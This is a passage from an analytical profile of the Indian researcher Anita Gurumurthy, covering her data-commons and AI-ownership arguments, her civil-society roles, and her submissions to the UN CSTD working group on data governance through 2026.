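The comparison with pastures is also strained. A village limits grazing because too many animals ruin the grass, whereas copying a pest record leaves the original intact. Singh and Gurumurthy replied that data works only as part of a larger system and that overuse can reduce its value. That is plausible where a company's advantage depends on knowing something others don't. But their main complaint was that too few people could use the data, which is the opposite of overgrazing. The comparison supports protecting communities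 better than it supports sharing data widely.

Indian lawyers were discussing similar ideas because a government committee had recommended community rights over non-personal data in 2020. IT for Change says its work informed that process. The Bar and Bench legal column *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data* described the demand for these rights as a call for distributive justice, with some basis in established legal principles. It objected that earlier government papers had used terms such as "societal commons" without developing them. *Data Sharing of Non-Personal Data* (Mittal, 2020), a brief on IT for Change's own website, examined how lawmakers could balance constitutional rights against a fairer distribution of data.

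Singh and Gurumurthy (2021) developed the theory further in *Economic Governance of Data*, arguing that existing efforts relied too much on individuals, markets and private property. Their scheme would keep private claims to data, but within a framework of community rights.

### AI as a question of ownership

Gurumurthy applies the same economic argument to AI. In *The wicked problem of AI governance*, a 2019 paper for the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, she and Chami argue that the pursuit of profit shapes and reinforces AI technologies. If so, a code of ethics for engineers will achieve little while companies' incentives stay the same.

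She presented this view at the 2020 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. According to the conference's record of her keynote, she wanted new frameworks for data ownership, data sovereignty, economic democracy and institutional ethics. She also argued that nobody could set norms for AI without considering which countries profit from it and whose idea of development prevails. In *An alternate AI framework for people and the planet*, a version of the keynote published by Bot Populi, she wrote that the United States and China were dividing up the rest of the world and called for an "ideas revolution" in data and AI.

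"Incremental approaches will not work", she added. Yet the data commons brief from the same year set out a practical transition with as little disruption as possible, in which existing practices would stay lawful until new rules arrived. The keynote was for researchers and the brief for policymakers, which may explain the difference in tone. It is unclear how a gradual law would produce the break with the existing order that she told the conference was necessary.

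Her proposals also depend on data being the scarce resource in AI. In 2020 she and Singh pointed out that companies were giving away costly AI software to attract more data. Leading companies now keep their most capable models closed, so control of data alone would not give a poorer country control of AI. The country would also need computing power and skilled people. *Unskewing the Data Value Chain* recognised this and called for public investment in infrastructure and AI capacity.

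She continued to work on data justice, later helping to write *Data Justice Policy Brief* (Gilwald, Howson and colleagues, 2025) with Singh and others for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The brief appeared on the OECD's website in May 2025, although they may have written it some time earlier.

Gurumurthy's emphasis differs from that of researchers who worry that advanced AI could escape human control. When she warned in the keynote article that "the planet's very sustenance is at stake", she was writing about corporate power and the division of the world economy. The summary of the platform research and the data commons brief describe risks from companies successfully using AI for their own purposes on people who have no say in it. Neither discusses loss of control over AI systems or catastrophic accidents involving them.

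## Her roles in civil society networks and UN processes

Gurumurthy has put these arguments to governments and the UN for about twenty years, in roles with very different powers. A civil society network can publish demands, but nobody has to answer them. A speaker at a UN meeting gets a few minutes and no part in the decision, and many UN consultations accept papers from anyone interested. An appointed member of a UN body can have more influence, because they may see drafts, comment on them and, where the body works by consensus, refuse to agree. Gurumurthy has an appointed seat of this kind on the UN's working group on data governance.

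### Networks and boards

Her longest known affiliation is with DAWN, a feminist network she had joined by 2006. DAWN and IT for Change work together on what they call feminist digital justice, and issued a declaration on it in 2023. The idea applies her 2004 argument about who owns ICTs to platforms and data. The partnership connects her with feminists who work on economic policy and health.

She also co-founded the Just Net Coalition, an international network of civil society groups working on digital justice. It came out of a meeting in New Delhi in February 2014, eight months after former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden began to reveal how widely the United States was monitoring the internet. Its founders thought that existing civil society groups said too little about corporate power and America's special position. They wanted governments to treat the internet as a common resource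 under democratic control, and they opposed giving companies an equal say with elected representatives over public policy.

Her Transnational Institute biography, which follows IT for Change's wording, lists several other positions. She is on the board of ETC Group, which campaigns on technology and corporate concentration, and on the council of the Platform Cooperativism Consortium in New York. She has served on the Paris Peace Forum's working group on algorithmic governance and has board roles at university centres in Australia and Britain. These posts let her influence what the organisations work on but give her no authority over public policy.

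### The dispute over who should make internet policy

In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society all take part in making policy. Much of civil society defends this model, for good reasons. Engineers, companies and users built the internet's standards and naming system with little direction from governments, and the system works. Many governments censor the internet, and a UN body in which only states decide would strengthen them. It would also leave their critics unrepresented, since the governments they criticize would speak for them.

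In *Submission to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*, Gurumurthy (2025) argued against "multistakeholderism", one of twelve recurring principles that the UN secretariat had identified by comparing 34 sets of data principles. She said it conflicts with accountability, another of the twelve. In her view, powerful countries and large corporations set the agenda in multistakeholder meetings, and gathering various interests for a dialogue between equals does not amount to participation from below. She wanted a defined institution that would weigh the competing interests and openly reach a decision in the public interest.

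In October 2011 India proposed a UN committee on internet policy, with 50 member states and advisory groups for companies, civil society and technical experts. IT for Change supported the proposal. Critics, including many in civil society, saw it as a plan for government control of the internet. IT for Change replied that one government, the United States, already held special powers over the naming system, and that a UN committee would at least spread control more fairly. India dropped the idea and endorsed the multistakeholder model in 2015. The United States gave up its formal oversight the next year. This addressed part of IT for Change's complaint but did not change the influence of companies.

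Her point about companies is hard to answer. A business with a large stake in a rule should give evidence about it, but there is no obvious reason for the business to help decide the rule. The other half of her position is weaker, because it relies on governments to represent their people. Her submission also does not specify who would run an institution that finds the public interest on a contested question.

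She has taken part in the processes she criticises. In 2024 she sat on a committee for NETmundial+10, a multistakeholder meeting in São Paulo. The meeting produced guidelines under which organisers of such processes should take account of differences in power between participants, a milder form of her own criticism.

### Summits, speeches and the Secretary-General's group

At the World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005, civil society groups could lobby and suggest wording, but governments adopted the results. Gurumurthy's involvement included a 2005 seminar in Bengaluru. The summit's second phase created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where she was invited to speak in Hyderabad in 2008, Guadalajara in 2016 and Geneva in 2017. Speeches at the IGF can have an effect only indirectly, through what officials and campaigners do afterwards.

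Gurumurthy was appointed to the UN Secretary-General's 10-Member Group, which governments created in 2015 as part of a scheme to help countries use science and technology for the UN's development goals. Its members come from civil society, business and science. They advise the UN agencies involved and help prepare a yearly forum, but do not negotiate agreements. The Transnational Institute's biography gives no dates for her term.

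UN member states negotiated the Global Digital Compact and adopted it in September 2024. Gurumurthy tried to influence the negotiations from outside. She and Nandini Chami wrote about the Compact for Bot Populi, an online magazine linked to IT for Change. In the title of one essay, they asked whether it was "back-sliding to a failed free-market playbook", and in another they asked what civil society should do now that it had arrived. Gurumurthy explained her objection on data in later UN papers. The Compact recognises the possible benefits of letting data cross borders and commits governments to consultations on how to do this "with trust". Gurumurthy thinks trust, in this sense, covers privacy and security but leaves out who controls the data and who makes money from it.

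### The working group on data governance

The Compact also provided for a CSTD working group on data governance. Its mandate included "considerations of sharing the benefits of data", a subject close to Gurumurthy's research since 2017. According to UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels*, the group has 27 state members and 27 others: eight from business, eight from civil society, seven from universities and four from technical bodies. Gurumurthy holds one of the civil society seats. The business members include people from Microsoft, Alibaba and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), so the group is the kind of body she had criticised.

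UNCTAD's *List of Participants* (2025) names her among the non-state members at the first meeting, held in Geneva and online on 1 and 2 May 2025. The members spent much of the meeting discussing the group's purpose. The CSTD's secretariat had drafted terms of reference that called for a report with "detailed proposals for interoperability and equitable benefit-sharing mechanisms" (CSTD, 2025). Interoperability is the ability of different data systems, or different countries' rules, to work together. The members decided to write new terms of reference from scratch.

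The United States had the most objections. According to UNCTAD's summary of the meeting, the United States considered data governance a national matter and thought the group should share information and build skills rather than write universal principles. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the fullest outside account of the group's first months, adds that the United States opposed a reference to the UN's development goals, while Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil and others wanted to keep the Compact's language. The United States also wanted every published text to require consensus, even a summary of disagreements.

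The members settled these questions in July. CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025) avoid the argument over wording by referring to the Compact, and require only a progress report to the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. Where members cannot agree, the chair writes a note setting out the different views without identifying any as the majority or minority view. This rule prevents opponents from deleting Gurumurthy's arguments, but it also means that a proposal most members support may appear in the report as one opinion among several.

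The group divided its work into four tracks, on principles, interoperability, sharing benefits and data flows. Each track had two co-facilitators, one from a government and one from outside government. Gurumurthy was not among the eight, so she had no special control over the summaries the group worked from. She could influence the work only through the meetings and her written responses. Observers also sent in a large number of responses.

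### What she argued

UNCTAD lists four responses from her, all dated 26 December 2025. This is probably the date the secretariat posted them, because every other response on the list has the same date. Her paper on principles is dated 25 August.

In that paper she objected to the assumption that sharing more data is always fair. When a government opens its data, large companies usually gain most, because they have the computers and staff to use it. She instead proposed "bounded openness", an idea from negotiations over the genetic sequences of plants and animals. People could use shared data under a licence, provided some of the resulting value went back to the public.

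She was also cautious about interoperability. Competition tends to increase when services at different levels work together, for example when a phone accepts several app stores. But she warned that links between services at the same level could entrench the biggest one. If users of a small social network could exchange messages with users of a dominant one, the dominant network might become even more central. The opposite could also happen, since people could leave the large network without losing touch with their friends. The effect probably depends on who sets the technical rules.

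Gurumurthy proposed a framework based on three principles: the sovereignty of all peoples over their data, solidarity between countries, and putting people and communities at the centre of decisions. Local, national and global bodies would each make the decisions best suited to their level. She also wanted regulators to apply the precautionary principle from environmental policy when deciding which digital innovations to permit.

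By the end of 2025, Gurumurthy thought the division into four tracks obscured the main disagreements. In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* (Gurumurthy, 2026), a January paper with contributions from four colleagues, she compared the submissions and found the same three disputes in all of them.

One question was whether privacy law is enough. She placed Canada, the ICC and Finland among those who thought that protecting individuals' personal data would be largely enough. She contrasted them with Iran, ETC Group and the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, which argued in different ways that communities or whole societies also have rights. She wanted the group to recognise collective rights to take part in decisions about data, to share in its benefits and to opt out of datasets. She also wanted narrower trade secret protection, so that a company could not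 keep exclusive control of data about society just because it had collected it.

Her grouping is a little unfair to Finland. According to her own annex, Finland complains in its submission that a few platforms are locking up markets, and proposes to break their hold by letting individuals decide where their data goes. Finland therefore agrees with her about the problem but not the remedy. She has a good objection to that remedy, though. One farmer who moves her records to another app gains little bargaining power, because the value lies in the combined records of thousands of farmers.

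ETC Group supplied much of her supporting material, but she is on its board, so its agreement with her is not independent. Among her other allies, Iran described collective data in its submission as a right of the country's entire population and asked for respect for states' sovereignty over data. A government that watches its citizens closely could use the same words to justify taking whatever data it wanted. Gurumurthy would not accept this, because she treats freedom from surveillance as one of the rights that must accompany data flows. But she moves between peoples, communities, nations and states as if their interests were the same. In *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development*, a summary of the January paper, Gurumurthy (2026) calls states' freedom to regulate data flows "a non-negotiable" but offers communities no comparable protection from their own states.

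A second dispute was over interoperability between countries' laws. The ICC wanted governments to recognise one another's rules, so that a company could comply once and operate in many countries. Gurumurthy feared that poorer countries would end up adopting the standards of richer ones. She preferred agreements that specify who may use data and for what purpose, and pointed to the African Union's policy, which aims to let data move around the continent while respecting each country's control over it.

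The sharpest disagreement was over data crossing borders. Canada told the group that it seeks binding promises in trade agreements not to restrict data flows or require local storage, with exceptions for legitimate public policy. The ICC called the choice between data flows and national control a "false dichotomy". Gurumurthy wanted to take data flows out of trade negotiations. She argued that trade agreements put market access first and are hard to change when technology does, and that the exceptions do not guarantee a country's right to regulate. She proposed "data flows with data rights", in deliberate contrast to "data free flow with trust", the phrase that Canada and several companies use. Her proposal would allow governments to require local storage where this helped build up domestic industry.

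Supporters of open data flows could cite studies by the OECD and the World Trade Organization that project gains in total output. Gurumurthy correctly answered that such totals do not show who gains, but she did not estimate what open flows cost poorer countries. A rule requiring local storage may also hurt a small Indian or Kenyan company that rents cheap computing abroad more than it hurts Amazon, which can afford to build a data centre in each large market. Her strongest argument is for keeping the choice open, because a country that has signed a trade agreement cannot easily experiment.

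### The report to the General Assembly

The group fell behind schedule. Its first chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died in 2025, and Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota became interim chair. That autumn, Digital Watch reported that members did not know whether the report had to be ready by the opening of the General Assembly's session or could come later in the session. The original plan was to finish meeting by April 2026.

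At its fifth meeting, in March 2026, the working group was still discussing an outline. According to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, the agenda included the links between the tracks, the subject of Gurumurthy's paper two months earlier. Her paper may have helped put the topic on the agenda, but the group would have had to discuss it anyway to draft a single report from four sets of notes.

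In June the members discussed a "zero draft", the first full text for negotiation (UNCTAD, *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, 2026). UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* announced another round for 8 and 9 September, and its *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* announced one more for 4 and 5 November, still with the aim of "preparing the progress report". The session runs until September 2027, so a late report could still fall within it. UNCTAD's meeting pages do not include a final version, and it is too early to tell whether her proposals stayed in the text.

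The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, whose chief executive Claire Melamed is one of the working group's vice-chairs, published a brief on AI for the members. It quotes only one sentence of the zero draft, on the need for coordinated governance of AI and data. The brief's recommendations are much closer to Gurumurthy's views. The partnership considers individual consent inadequate once companies combine data for AI, and recommends data trusts and cooperatives through which communities could negotiate. It also warns that uniform rules for data flows could deepen inequality, though it sees more promise than Gurumurthy does in shared technical standards.

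In a paper for a CSTD panel on 6 November, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET, 2026) similarly recommended that governments recognise communal consent and community stewardship of data. ODET does not credit these ideas to Gurumurthy, and they have many other advocates, including indigenous peoples' organisations. At most, it seems that views she has held since 2020 are no longer unusual in UN discussions.

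ODET also identified a practical problem for her. Once someone combines a dataset with others or uses it to train an AI system, it is very hard to work out how much of the value came from that dataset. A rule that returns value to the source community therefore needs a way to calculate the community's share. ODET suggested that setting the terms when people first get access was more promising. It described a South African speech dataset that African researchers can use for free, while other users pay a fee that funds the collection of more local data. This is a workable form of bounded openness, but it suits a dataset with a clear owner and would be harder to apply to the data a ride-hailing company gathers from millions of trips.

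### The New Delhi summit and other recognition

Gurumurthy has also served in two advisory roles, as a fellow at the UN University and as a participant in the T20, the group of think tanks that sends policy proposals to the G20 governments.

Gurumurthy was a speaker and a host at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. IT for Change (2026) lists panels on women in AI, on the Global South's leadership in AI governance and on a possible international agreement to enforce "red lines", meaning limits on unacceptable risks and harms. IT for Change also brought together more than 40 organisations and researchers to discuss the conditions, including economic and ecological ones, that AI should meet from the start. Before the summit, it joined three consultations run by the chairs of the summit's official working groups.

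Her closest contact with governments came at a closed discussion on how states should direct AI and digital infrastructure, which IT for Change organised with the Australian government and two other bodies. She took part alongside Australian and Austrian officials, according to *Shaping a Pro-Human AI Future* (Rodriguez, 2026), a report by one of the co-organisers. Its main recommendation was that governments should favour safe and open-source AI in their own purchasing. This is more modest than her 2020 call for an "ideas revolution", but a ministry could act on it without a treaty.

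MIT Sloan Management Review India later put her on its AI50 list of people shaping the country's AI. The magazine wrote that she asks in her work "who gains power when data becomes central to economies", as quoted in IT for Change's *Anita Gurumurthy featured in MIT Sloan Management Review India's 'AI50'*.
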